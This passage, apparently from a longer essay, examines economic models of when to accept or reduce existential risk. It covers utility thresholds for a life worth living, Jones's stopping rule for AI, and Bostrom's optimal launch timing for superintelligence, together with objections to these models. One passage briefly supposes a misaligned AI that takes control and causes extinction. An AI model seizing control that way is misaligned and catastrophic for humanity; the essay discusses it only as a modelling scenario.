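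A higher constant doesn't change the utility lost from the first sacrifice, because a unit of consumption still adds the same utility. But it raises the gain from that sacrifice, because each year that a catastrophe would destroy has more utility. The table shows approximate solutions of the published simulation with γ = 1.5, where only the constant varies and the paths of technology and hazard before onset stay the same.

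| V in 2024 | Neutral level, as a share of 2024 consumption | Gain from the first sacrifice in 2024, as a share of its cost | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 25% | about 2066 |
| 3 | 16% | 35% | about 2057 |
| 4 | 11% | 45% | about 2049 |
| 5 | 8% | 55% | about 2043 |
| 8 | 4% | 85% | about 2029 |

Doubling V from 4 to 8 brings the onset forward by about 20 years, and halving the discount rate brings it forward by slightly more. Doubling V also makes the planner stricter after onset. In the long run, the hazard at each technology level would be about a third lower, though it would fall at the same rate. If γ were 1 or less, a higher constant could only delay catastrophe, because welfare from consumption grows without limit and eventually makes any fixed addition negligible.

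This calculation uses only V today and the value of consumption at or above today's level. A planner whose people will never again be as poor as Zimbabweans were in 1995 can decide when to begin without settling whether life at that level is worth living. The neutral level matters only if sacrifices for safety would reduce consumption towards it, or if the planner has to judge lives that were that poor.

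## Was early life worth living?

In the published simulation, consumption is twice the neutral level in 1949 and grows by 2 percent a year. If it had grown at the same rate before then, it would have been at the neutral level about 35 years earlier. This implies that the average life before about 1914 was worse than no life.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner avoid the problem in their main results by assuming that technology starts above the neutral level. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses the same kind of utility function to estimate what a planner would pay for AI safety research, and it also assumes that consumption never falls below the neutral level.

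The problem does appear in one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's proofs about the distant past. In a poor enough society, each year of life has a welfare of −1 or worse. Far enough back, so many of these years lie ahead that they outweigh all the later good. This makes v negative, and the planner does nothing for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that this "takes the model too literally", because it assumes that technology has always grown exponentially. They defend only the weaker claim that large sacrifices for safety would not have been best when people were poor, which could be true even if every past life was worth living.

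### How the date moves

The table shows when average consumption passes the neutral level. The middle column assumes 2 percent growth throughout and a V of 4 in 2024. The last column uses American incomes and a V of 4.87 in 2006.

| γ | Steady 2% growth | American incomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1824 | before 1820 |
| 1.5 | 1914 | about 1850 |
| 2 | 1944 | 1890s |
| 3 | 1969 | 1930s |

The American dates are rough. Using log utility, Adhami and colleagues calculate that V in the United States rose roughly in a straight line from slightly below 2 in 1820 to nearly 5 in 2019. Under that assumption, a rise of 3 in V means consumption grew about twentyfold, or 1.5 percent a year. The last column applies the other values of γ to that path.

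The model's assumption of steady growth cannot hold for the more distant past. World consumption is now about $9,000 per person a year. If it had grown by 2 percent a year for 300 years, it would have been $22 in 1724, too little for anyone to survive on. Real incomes in earlier centuries stayed close to subsistence, so the model makes the distant past look far worse than it was.

Inequality moves the date the other way. Suppose half of a society consumes 0.5 times the neutral level and the other half 1.5 times. Average consumption is at the neutral level, but at γ = 1.5 average welfare is −0.23, because the poor lose more than the rich gain.

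Adhami and colleagues also put V in Ethiopia in 2019 at just under 2, about the same as in the United States in 1820. If γ is 1.5 instead of 1, both values fall to about −0.4, which implies that life was not worth living in either place. Researchers can at least ask people in poor countries today how they see their lives.

### Death, hunger and violence

The case that early life was bad starts with child deaths. Everyone lived by hunting and gathering until about 12,000 years ago. In the modern hunter-gatherer societies for which Holden Karnofsky found figures in *Was life better in hunter-gatherer times?*, about 20 percent of children died before the age of 1 and 35 percent before 15. Some archaeological and other sources put the share who died before 15 above 50 percent. In rich countries today, it is below 1 percent.

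Those who survived were short, which suggests that they were badly fed as children. In six of seven foraging societies, the average man was under 5 feet 3 inches tall, compared with 5 feet 9 inches in the United States. Skeletons from before agriculture suggest that people then were somewhat taller, but still much shorter than people today.

Rates of violent death varied widely. Among the Murngin of Australia, 330 people per 100,000 died violently each year, a risk of about 12 percent over 40 years. Among the !Kung of southern Africa, the rate was 42 per 100,000, not far above high estimates for the United States today.

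This is good evidence that early lives were shorter and harder than ours, but weaker evidence that they were worse than no life. The model assigns welfare to each year that someone lives. A child who died at 1 lost many years but lived through few bad ones, and people who survived childhood accounted for most of the years lived in any early society. Child deaths lowered the welfare of those years mainly through the illness that caused them and the grief of the survivors. We have no record of how people felt between disasters, which we would need to show that the average year was bad.

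### Leisure, company and happiness

In 1966 the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins called foragers "the original affluent society". He argued that they wanted little and could get it by working far fewer hours than people in industrial countries. One of his main examples was the Ju/'hoansi (also called the !Kung), who reportedly worked 12 to 19 hours a week.

Later anthropologists found that this figure covered only the time people spent in the bush looking for food. According to Robert Kelly's textbook *The Lifeways of Hunter-Gatherers*, which Karnofsky quotes, the Ju/'hoansi worked well over 40 hours a week, including cooking, making tools, carrying water and caring for children. The Ache of Paraguay worked nearly 70. Some of Sahlins's Australian data came from an experiment of a few days with nine adults who had no dependants and little reason to gather much food.

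The criticism rebuts the claim of unusual leisure but leaves open whether the work was unpleasant, and a good deal of it was probably sociable. Karnofsky lists friendship, freedom, meaning and the quality of romantic relationships as unknown for this period.

The most direct evidence that foragers are happy is a 2020 survey of 145 Hadza, who live in Tanzania. Their average happiness was 5.83 on a seven-point scale, higher than in a Polish comparison group and in every other society in the study's table. In a follow-up post, *Hunter-gatherer happiness*, Karnofsky calls the study well done but doubts that the finding would hold up. The study covers only one society, the Hadza may have understood the questions differently from the Poles, and richer countries usually report more happiness. These are good reasons to doubt that the Hadza are happier than Poles, but the question here is whether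 they are happy enough to prefer their lives to no life, and the survey is some evidence that they are.

Karnofsky thinks that people before agriculture probably lived somewhat better than later farmers, although worse than people in rich countries today. In *Did life get better during the pre-industrial era?*, he finds that incomes and technology grew slowly over the 10,000 years before industrialization, without a clear improvement in the quality of life. If that is right, consumption is a poor measure of welfare for most of history, and a planner can't use it to date when lives became good.

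### Asking people where the neutral point lies

Researchers have tried to find the neutral level by asking people to place it on a 0-to-10 life satisfaction scale. *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (Dupret and Plant, 2026) collects eight such estimates, which range from 0.56 to 6.05 and average 2.82.

| What respondents judged | Where | Neutral point |
|---|---|---|
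| When life is worse than dying | Ghana and Kenya | 0.56 |
| When life is no longer worth living | UK | 1.26 |
| Time they would give up for a better life | UK | 2.00 |
| Policies that save people from dying | Brazil, China, UK | 2.39 |
| When they would prefer being alive to being dead | probably UK | 2.49 |
| Policies that save people from non-existence | Brazil, China, UK | 2.54 |
| Where satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance | UK | 5.30 |
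| The least acceptable level for living another year | probably UK | 6.05 |

Much of the spread comes from how the questions were worded. British respondents in one pilot study gave 1.26 or 5.30 depending on the question. Most of the samples are small, with only 70 people in Ghana and Kenya. The largest sample, 1,800 people, answered the two questions about policies, and their answers suggest that people see little difference between dying and never existing. This somewhat supports the assumption that a life worth continuing is also worth starting.

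The choice of neutral point can greatly change a valuation. Thirty more years at a satisfaction of 7 count as 60 points if the neutral point is 5, and as 150 if it is 2. Dupret and Plant find no easy way to choose. A neutral point of 5 fits the idea that someone neither satisfied nor dissatisfied has zero welfare, but it implies that extending the lives of very many people would be bad for them. With a neutral point of 0, even a life of constant agony could not be bad. They suggest that the right neutral point depends on what welfare is. A life should be neutral when its pleasures and pains balance if welfare consists of happiness, but if it consists of people's own judgement of their lives, each person may also set the neutral point.

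William MacAskill guesses in his book *What We Owe the Future* that about 10 percent of people alive today have lives below neutral. *Global life satisfaction distribution*, a blog post that quotes him, estimates 6.4 percent, using survey results from 142 countries and a neutral point of 0.95. The post uses the wrong constant to convert confidence intervals into standard deviations, which about doubles the estimated spread of answers within each country. A rough correction lowers the estimate to 2 percent. With the same correction, about 14 percent of people would be below a neutral point of 2.82, and about half below 5.30.

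These figures compare answers across countries, which may be unreliable. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (2025) compares two standard survey questions about how people rate their lives and finds that the two produce different country rankings, in ways that vary from survey to survey. MacAskill himself warns that such surveys are better evidence of who is better off than of anyone's absolute welfare.

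Whole societies may still fall below neutral. Our World in Data (2025) reports that two-thirds of Afghans rated their lives at 0 or 1, the lowest result in data going back to 1946. By most of the neutral points in the table, the majority of Afghans would have lives not worth living. But Afghanistan scores far below every other country, including other very poor ones, so low consumption alone cannot explain the result.

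The surveys are therefore evidence against a simple income threshold for a life worth living. Most people in poor countries seem to value their lives, and some societies are miserable for reasons that consumption doesn't reflect. This makes it more likely that many early lives were worth living, though we have no surveys of the people who lived them.

### Utility near subsistence

The formula's own verdict on early life deserves little trust, because it depends on how utility behaves at very low consumption. At γ = 1.5, the best possible year has a welfare of 2, but there is no limit to how bad a year can be:

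| Consumption, as a share of the neutral level | Welfare of one year |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 50% | −0.83 |
| 25% | −2 |
| 10% | −4.3 |
| 1% | −18 |

Under the formula, a year at a quarter of the neutral level is as bad as the best possible year is good. Applying a V of 4 to average world consumption gives a neutral level of $1,000 a year. A quarter of that is $250, close to the least anyone can survive on. No study of saving, investment or wages in a rich country could show that such a year is that bad. Researchers estimate γ from people who consume many times more, and the formula extends those estimates to conditions that none of those people has experienced.

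People's behaviour also fits the formula badly. It implies that a person living at half the neutral level, with no prospect of improvement, would prefer to die, yet people in desperate poverty usually go to great lengths to stay alive. Fear of death and duties to children explain part of this. Hope may explain more, but before industrialization incomes grew far too slowly for people to expect to become much richer.

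A deeper problem is that the formula assumes a given amount of consumption always brings the same welfare. Trammell points out in *Utility Growth and the VSL* that most people would prefer a large enough quantity of the goods sold in London in 2025 to an unlimited quantity of those sold there in 1500. The welfare people get from consumption therefore depends on the date as well as the amount, so today's utility function may not fit the past.

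Trammell proposes to measure welfare over time without a fixed utility function. If economists know how fast the money value of a life-year grows, and can infer from interest rates how fast an extra dollar loses its worth, they can work out the growth of welfare:

growth of welfare = growth in the value of a life-year + discount rate − interest rate.

In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) applied this idea to lifetime welfare in the United States and found that it may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, whereas the usual formulas give roughly a doubling. On that estimate, life in 1940 was much worse relative to today than the growth model implies, but it was still better than death, since the method starts from what people were willing to pay to avoid dying.

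The estimate is fragile. If the right interest rate is 4 percentage points higher than the Treasury bill rate, lifetime welfare fell by more than half over the same period. Trammell also notes that people may have become more afraid of death for reasons unrelated to how good their lives are.

Trammell's argument about new products also applies to future growth. If they are a reason to reject what the model implies about 1700, they also have to be counted when predicting what a much richer society will want. They may keep extra consumption valuable as people get richer, so Trammell sees less reason than economists usually do to expect growth to keep making people more concerned with safety.

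### When a society with bad lives has a future worth protecting

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the formula is right and early lives were bad. A planner might still want the society to survive, because v also counts the better lives to come. With no hazard and steady growth, everyone consumes A, and the value of the future when γ is above 1 is

v = [1/ρ − A^(1−γ)/(ρ + (γ−1)g)] / (γ−1).

The first term in the brackets gives the ceiling on v. The second is what the society loses because its people are not yet infinitely rich. It shrinks as A rises, and v is positive only if

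A > (1 + (γ−1)g/ρ)^(−1/(γ−1)).

The table gives this threshold at γ = 1.5. The last column shows how long a society starting at the threshold must wait until the average life is worth living.

| Growth, g | Discount rate, ρ | Lowest A with a positive v | Wait for lives worth living |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 0.44 | 41 years |
| 2% | 0.2% | 0.03 | 179 years |
| 0.05% | 2% | 0.98 | 50 years |
| 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.79 | 471 years |

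In the published simulation, A passes 0.44 in about 1874. Including the dangers of later technology changes that date by less than a year. Between 1874 and 1914, the planner would have valued the society's survival even though the average life was below neutral.

With growth of 0.05 percent a year, which is closer to pre-industrial conditions, an impatient planner would value the future only if life were already almost neutral. Foreseeing faster growth would make a large difference. Suppose a society is stuck at 80 percent of the neutral level until growth of 2 percent begins. Then v is positive only if growth begins within about 57 years at ρ = 2 percent, or within about 1,000 years at ρ = 0.2 percent. A planner in the Middle Ages who foresaw the Industrial Revolution would therefore have wanted humanity to survive only if the planner was patient.

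The planner gets this result by weighing the misery of some generations against the happiness of later ones. Someone who thinks that good lives cannot make up for other people's bad ones would reject this calculation, however little the planner discounts the future.

### What the answer changes for early precaution

In the main model, the answer makes no difference to what an early planner should do. In 1914 of the simulation, A is 1 and v is about 32. The gain from the first small sacrifice, as a share of its cost, is then

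2 × 0.00012 × 32 = 0.8 percent.

Even if v were at its ceiling of 100, the share would be only 2.4 percent. The ceiling would be higher if early lives were better than the formula implies, but raising V in 2024 from 4 to 8 raises the ceiling only to 167 and the share to 4 percent. If v is negative, the sacrifice brings no gain. The planner should therefore spend nothing on safety whether early lives were good or bad.

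At the simulation's hazard, v would have to exceed about 4,200 to justify a sacrifice in 1914, which is possible only with a discount rate below 0.05 percent a year. If v were 32, a threat with a 1.6 percent chance of causing extinction that year would justify a sacrifice. That chance is about 130 times the simulation's hazard. With a danger that large, it would matter a great deal whether v was positive or negative.

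The sign of v also matters in the variant where the first unit of safety is extremely productive, since even a very poor society should then sacrifice something if v is positive and nothing otherwise. But the sign hardly affects how much to sacrifice. Even if v is positive, the best sacrifice in 1914 would be only about one part in four million of consumption, which is about a fortieth of a cent a year for someone living on $1,000 a year.

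### Counting extinction as a gain

A planner with a negative v would consider extinction an improvement. Many people will object that no acceptable planner could think this way, and that a model that allows it must be wrong.

In the model, such a planner can increase the danger only by having society consume more, and at x = 1 society already consumes everything it can. The objection still stands, because the planner would refuse to prevent a catastrophe even if prevention were free.

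The worry that early lives were not worth living gets some of its force from mixing up the past with the future. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, separates the question of whether human history has been worth it from the question of whether humanity should continue. To answer the second, we compare futures that share the same past. Even if most lives before 1914 were bad, that is no reason to welcome extinction now, because nothing can undo those lives. In the simulation, v is about 70 in 2024.

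The simplest fix for a planner in an earlier century is to count v as zero whenever it is negative. The planner would then no longer welcome extinction, but would have no reason to prevent it either, so the best policy would be the same in both versions of the model.

A stronger fix is to give survival a value of its own. Mogensen cites philosophers who think that humanity, like other valuable things that already exist, is worth conserving. If K is that value, the gain from a small cut in consumption becomes proportional to δ(v + K), and a large enough K outweighs any negative v. This departs from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's objective, and the size of K has to be settled by moral argument because it can't be inferred from markets.

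Other philosophers accept the conclusion the objection treats as absurd. David Benatar argues that it would be better if there were no more people, even in rich societies. Todd May thinks we should take seriously the idea that human extinction would be desirable because of the suffering people inflict on animals. Karnofsky concludes in *Has life gotten better?* that the industrial era has improved life for humans but not for animals. The growth models leave animals out, and a planner who included them might find that v is negative even in a society where every human life is good. Stumpe (2024) argues in *Lives not worth living?* that it is very uncertain whether most lives, human or animal, contain more good than bad.

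That uncertainty favours survival, because a surviving society can learn more about what makes lives good and improve the bad ones, while extinction rules out both. The formula also gives negative values at the consumption levels where we have the least evidence about welfare. An early planner who found v slightly below zero would have had much more reason to doubt the utility function than to let humanity die out.

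## When to stop or delay a risky technology

In the growth model, technology advances whatever the planner does, and the planner decides only how much of it people may use. In other models, the planner can stop technological development. The risk in these models is transition risk, which comes with each new step, so a society that stops developing is safe. Precaution means halting, or waiting until the next step is less dangerous. The next section drops the assumption that stopping is safe.

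### Russian roulette

In *Life and Growth*, Jones imagines a society in which almost every new idea raises consumption but a rare one may kill a great many people, or everyone. He asks whether it should keep inventing forever or eventually decide that it is rich enough to stop.

In his simplest version, each generation chooses its own growth. If consumption grows by a proportion g over the generation, the hazard is k × g, where k measures how dangerous growth is. The best choice satisfies

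1 + g = 1/(kV),

where V is the value of a life-year in years of consumption. Growth slows as life becomes more valuable and ends when V reaches 1/k.

If k = 0.1, growth ends when V reaches 10. In Jones's example with γ = 0.5, V stays at 2 however rich people become, so each generation consumes five times as much as the one before and accepts a hazard of 0.4, which leaves a 67 percent chance of survival. If the danger is extinction, society has about a 2 percent chance of lasting ten generations, and catastrophe is eventually certain.

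When γ is 1 or more, V rises without limit as people get richer, so it eventually reaches 10. This happens at 11 times the neutral level if γ = 2, at 36 times if γ = 1.5, and at about 22,000 times if γ = 1. Growth slows to a stop as society approaches that level, and a society that has survived until then is safe.

Log utility (γ = 1) is therefore enough for survival in Jones's model, where a society can end the danger by stopping the technology. The same utility function leads to certain catastrophe in the growth model, because society has to keep cutting the hazard forever.

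In Jones's more detailed model, where researchers can also work on life-saving ideas, growth slows, for example from 4 percent a year to 1 percent, but never ends. A complete halt is the best policy only if society has no good way to make progress safer.

### The stopping rule

The same comparison works for any technology that brings both growth and danger. Suppose one more year of development raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. In every later year, people gain a tenth of a year's consumption. They also lose, on average, 1 percent of every later year, and each of those years is worth V years of consumption. The gain is 0.1 and the loss is 0.01 × V, so development should stop when V reaches 10. In general, the planner stops when

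V = g/δ,

the growth rate divided by the hazard rate. The discount rate and the size of the population drop out, because they scale the gain and the loss equally.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) applies this rule to artificial intelligence. He supposes that AI raises growth to 10 percent a year, five times the American average over the past 150 years, and that each year of using it brings a 1 percent risk of extinction. He calls his hazard figures "completely made up". For simplicity, he assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once and that consumption stays constant afterward.

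He sets V at 6 for Americans today, based on a value of a statistical life of $10 million. The planner should run the AI until V reaches 10.

With log utility, V rises by 1 whenever the logarithm of consumption rises by 1. Consumption must therefore grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years at 10 percent growth. The chance of surviving those years is e^(−0.4), or 67 percent, so the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction.

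At γ = 2, V + 1 is proportional to consumption, so consumption needs to rise only by a factor of 11/7, or about 1.57. This takes 4.5 years and carries a risk of about 4 percent. At γ = 3, the AI runs for 2.4 years, with a risk of about 2 percent. All these results agree with Jones's table.

Jones does not report results for γ = 1.5, the central value in the growth model, but his formula implies that the planner runs the AI for about 8 years and accepts a risk of 8 percent. If V starts at 4, as in the growth model, instead of 6, these figures rise to 14 years and 13 percent.

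If the hazard is 2 percent a year instead of 1 percent, the stopping point falls to V = 5. V is already above 5 for Americans, so the planner never starts using the technology, even with log utility. The same is true for any hazard above 1.67 percent. The next table covers smaller hazards.

| Yearly hazard | Years of use, γ = 1 | Total risk, γ = 1 | Years of use, γ = 2 | Total risk, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
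| 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5% | 7 | 10% | 0.9 | 1% |
| 1% | 40 | 33% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 0.5% | 140 | 50% | 11 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 940 | 61% | 27 | 3% |

With log utility, the planner accepts more total risk when the yearly hazard is lower, because the planner runs the AI for so much longer. The total risk approaches 63 percent as the yearly hazard approaches zero. The bottom row is an extreme case, since no economy could grow by 10 percent a year for 940 years. At γ = 2, the planner accepts a total risk of at most about 5.4 percent, whatever the hazard.

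Jones also points out that rich and poor people would disagree about when to stop. With γ = 2 and a hazard of 2 percent, anyone consuming less than 86 percent of the American average would want to run the AI for a while, while everyone above that level would want to stop it at once.

### Infinite consumption and longer lives

Jones's second model removes two simplifications. Consumption now grows by 2 percent a year without AI, and growth takes time. The danger becomes a single gamble, in which AI either kills everyone when society adopts it or never does. The planner adopts it if

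(1 − risk) × value of the future with AI > value of the future without AI.

The table gives the highest risk the planner would accept. In the columns for a singularity, AI makes consumption infinite immediately. In the columns for longer lives, it also cuts the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth and longer lives | Singularity and longer lives |
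|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

At γ = 2, infinite consumption is worth little more than 10 percent growth. A year at today's consumption already provides six-sevenths of the maximum possible welfare, and ordinary growth would close much of the remaining gap. A singularity therefore raises the value of the future by less than 8 percent. With γ at 1 or below, welfare has no upper limit, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction to reach a singularity. Jones finds this unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer a higher γ.

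A planner with a high γ will again accept a large risk of extinction if the technology also lengthens lives. A high γ makes extra goods nearly worthless to rich people, but not extra years of life. The model's planner discounts at 1 percent a year plus the death rate, or 2 percent in total, so a permanent stream of good years is worth 50 years. Halving the death rate lowers the total to 1.5 percent and raises the stream's value to about 67 years. This gain alone justifies a 25 percent risk of extinction, whatever γ is.

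A more patient planner accepts even more risk. Jones lowers the discount rate so that the totals are 0.55 percent without AI and 0.05 percent with it. The stream is then worth 11 times as much with AI, and at γ = 2 the planner accepts a risk of up to 91 percent. If AI brought a singularity but did not lengthen lives, the same cut in the discount rate would lower the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent.

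Part of this large effect comes from population growth. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. In his second example, the same number of people are born each year. Doubling their lifespans then doubles total welfare in any year, so a planner who doesn't discount would accept up to a 50 percent chance of extinction, which is still very high but well below 91 percent. The acceptable risk would be even lower if a larger population ran short of land or other resources.

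The choice is also now or never, which makes gambling look better than it would if society could wait. Suppose safety work lowered the risk by 10 percent of its current level each year. By my reckoning from Jones's equations,

 at γ = 2 the planner would adopt a life-extending AI only once the risk had fallen to about 5 percent, instead of accepting 29 percent today. Without longer lives, the threshold would fall from 4.9 to about 1.6 percent. Jones acknowledges that waiting may be best for as long as the risk can still come down.

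He also notes that his planner treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people consider the chance of extinction much worse. A planner who agreed with them, like the multiplicative planner of Bommier and colleagues, would accept less risk.

### What a different γ changes

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner similarly ask how much existential risk a planner would tolerate for faster growth, and how much the planner would pay to remove that risk. They consider AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. Output could then grow about as fast as computing power, which has historically grown 20 to 30 percent a year.

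Growiec and Prettner compare AI scenarios for γ of 0.7, 1, 1.5 and 2. In the best scenario, the AI's goals match human flourishing and everyone becomes vastly richer. In the bad ones, an AI with other goals takes control. People may then die out immediately, or later, once a background danger has built up or the AI has gained a new capability.

They find that even a low probability of extinction justifies large spending on safety research. If nobody can reduce the risk to zero, the planner may prefer not to develop such AI at all. This second result depends on welfare having an upper bound. Jones's formula gives a rough idea of how much γ matters. The table shows the highest one-time risk his planner would accept at each of the four values of γ if AI did not lengthen lives.

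| γ | 10% growth | 25% growth | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | any risk below 100% | any risk below 100% | any risk below 100% |
| 1 | 36% | 62% | any risk below 100% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 14% | 17% |
| 2 | 5% | 6% | 7% |

At γ = 0.7, growth of 25 percent raises welfare by about 7.5 percent a year in the long run. This exceeds the planner's discount rate, so the future with AI has infinite value.

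Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that welfare without a ceiling can reverse their conclusion, but they call this case counterfactual. Estimates of γ in economics average about 1, which doesn't support such confidence. Their case for safety spending is stronger, because it holds even when the planner would accept the risk. In Jones's model, if AI would bring 25 percent growth and a 10 percent risk of extinction, removing that risk is worth about 92 years of current consumption per person at γ = 1 and about 21 years at γ = 2. At γ = 2 the planner would have refused the AI anyway, so the only benefit of removing the risk is the extra growth.

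Growiec and Prettner leave out accidents and deliberate misuse by people, so they may understate the danger. They may also overstate the benefits, because they assume that energy and other hardware never limit growth.

### Counting only people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) reaches a much bolder conclusion by taking a person-affecting view, which here means counting only people who are alive now. Superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, might cure ageing and most diseases. Without it, about 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom therefore rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and instead compares the choice to a patient's decision about risky surgery for a fatal disease.

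He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, their yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old and stays there, which gives them about 1,400 years. Launching it now is better than never launching it if

(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below 97 percent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if life also became twice as good.

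The more realistic choice is when to launch. Waiting gives researchers time to make the AI safer, but people die in the meantime. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400) and r the rate at which safety work lowers the risk. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, r is 0.105 and p* is 19 percent. At that level of risk, another year of safety work would lower the chance of a fatal launch by about 2 percentage points. But during that year about 2.5 percent of people would die of ordinary causes, and most of them would have lived to benefit from a successful launch. The two effects roughly cancel, so further waiting gains nothing. A risk that starts at 50 percent takes 9.4 years to fall to this level.

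Both faster and slower progress in reducing the risk can shorten the best delay. If the risk falls by 50 percent a year, the best delay is 3.9 years. If it falls by 1 percent a year, waiting helps so little that it is best to launch immediately, at a risk of 50 percent.

### What lengthens or shortens the delay

Bostrom then adds discounting, a better quality of life and a diminishing value of extra years. The table shows the best delay for several starting risks and rates of progress.

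| Assumptions | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 80% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year | 80% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | none | 14.3 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | none | 27.1 years |
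| 3% discount rate, life ten times as good | none | 4.1 years | 8.6 years | none | 3 months |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good, diminishing value of years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |

Discounting lengthens the delay because most of the benefit comes far in the future. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years has a discounted value of about 33 years, and one of 40 years has a discounted value of about 18. Success is then worth less than twice as much as an ordinary life, instead of 35 times as much. With no safety progress, the highest risk worth taking falls from 97 to 44 percent.

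The prospect of a better life after the launch shortens the delay, because people are more eager to reach it. This effect has a limit, because even an infinitely good life is worth waiting for if waiting makes it more likely. With a 3 percent discount rate and 10 percent yearly progress, a risk above 34 percent is worth reducing before the launch, however good life afterwards would be. If the improvement in life is large enough, discounting favours an earlier launch instead of a later one, because impatient people want the better life soon.

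Many people would refuse a gamble with even chances of doubling their remaining life or dying immediately. Bostrom represents this with constant relative risk aversion, applied to total life-years instead of consumption. He takes a coefficient of 0.26 from studies of health choices, which makes the gamble worth the same as keeping about 78 percent of one's remaining life for certain. This moderately lengthens most delays. A coefficient of 1 or more would be unusable here because it would make immediate death infinitely bad.

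Even these more cautious people launch while the risk is still high. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, they launch when it reaches about 21 percent.

Bostrom's most practical suggestion is to pause after building artificial general intelligence (AGI) but before deploying it widely. He argues that researchers can learn most about safety once they have the real system. In one scenario, AGI is five years away, the starting risk is 50 percent, and safety work lowers the risk by 5 percent a year until AGI exists. The risk then falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, at 25 percent for the next year, and much more slowly after that. The best pause in this scenario lasts 1.3 years. If people could also speed up the work before AGI, the best choice would be to skip the five years entirely and still pause for 1.3 years.

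This advice to hurry and then pause depends on the assumed burst of safety progress and on developers still being able to stop at the critical moment. If competition makes a late pause impossible, hurrying gives up the slower safety progress and gains nothing.

The best pause would also be longer if, by the time AGI arrived, ordinary medicine had reduced death rates to the level expected from superintelligence. In the same scenario, it would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years. For a starting risk of 80 percent and a discount rate of 1.5 percent, it would be 22 years. Bostrom thinks such a breakthrough is more likely if AGI is decades away, but he doesn't estimate its probability.

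### Leaving out future people

The most serious objection to the basic model is that it gives no weight to the later generations that extinction would also prevent. Adding even a moderate concern for future people changes the answer a great deal, as the next table shows for a risk that starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year.

| Value of future generations | Best delay | Risk at launch |
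|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.4 years | 19% |
| As much as the 1,400 years each living person could gain | 17 years | 8% |
| Ten times as much | 39 years | 0.8% |
| A hundred times as much | 67 years | 0.04% |

In the third row, more than 60 percent of people alive today would die before the launch. The interests of present and future people therefore conflict, and a better estimate of the risk would not resolve the conflict.

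Readers raised this objection in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. One argued that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to risk everything for a small chance of immortality. The simple comparison does imply this, since it favours gambling on even a 4 percent chance of 1,400 more years of life. If an earlier generation had gambled and lost, no one born since would have existed.

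Bostrom argues that the implications of the person-affecting view are worth working out separately because it may form part of a more plausible moral view, though he doesn't claim that it is correct. That is a fair defence of the exercise, but it makes the delays in his tables only one input to a decision. The best delay is probably much longer on views that give future people substantial weight.

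Present people also care about more than their own years of life. Haggstrom argues in *Full speed ahead!* that most people would be appalled by the offer of a very long life at a high risk of killing everyone. Bostrom considers concern for relatives but expects its effects to roughly cancel, since grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake and younger people may want to hurry for their parents' sake. This doesn't cover a wish for humanity itself to continue, which he would leave to a separate analysis of existential risk.

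### Who bears the risk

Even when life expectancy averages 40 years, it varies widely from person to person. If the risk again starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait under Bostrom's formula is about 4 months for someone with 10 years left and almost 13 years for someone with 60 years left. No single launch date is best for both, and the person who wants to wait can't opt out of an early launch.

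Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier date for superintelligence, because sick, old and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait. He responds to the objection that the young should come first because the old have already had a full life. People may see little value in great age, he replies, mainly because it now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, most of whom would give up no more than a month of a remaining year for excellent health.

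This is a good reply about the value of old age, but it doesn't answer the young person's complaint about facing a risk for someone else's benefit. The model also assumes that everyone shares in the longer lives. Bostrom notes that the countries and people who lead the work might benefit more, but sets that problem aside. If only some people gained, the rest would face the danger for little or no reward.

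Haggstrom objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but can still use a risk analysis. The analogy fails on consent, because a patient can refuse an operation but most people would have no say in whether superintelligence is launched.

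### Use as policy advice

Haggstrom also worries that politicians or AI executives will treat the calculations as a reason to hurry. He accuses Bostrom of leaving himself room to disown the conclusion by presenting it as merely what follows from one moral view.

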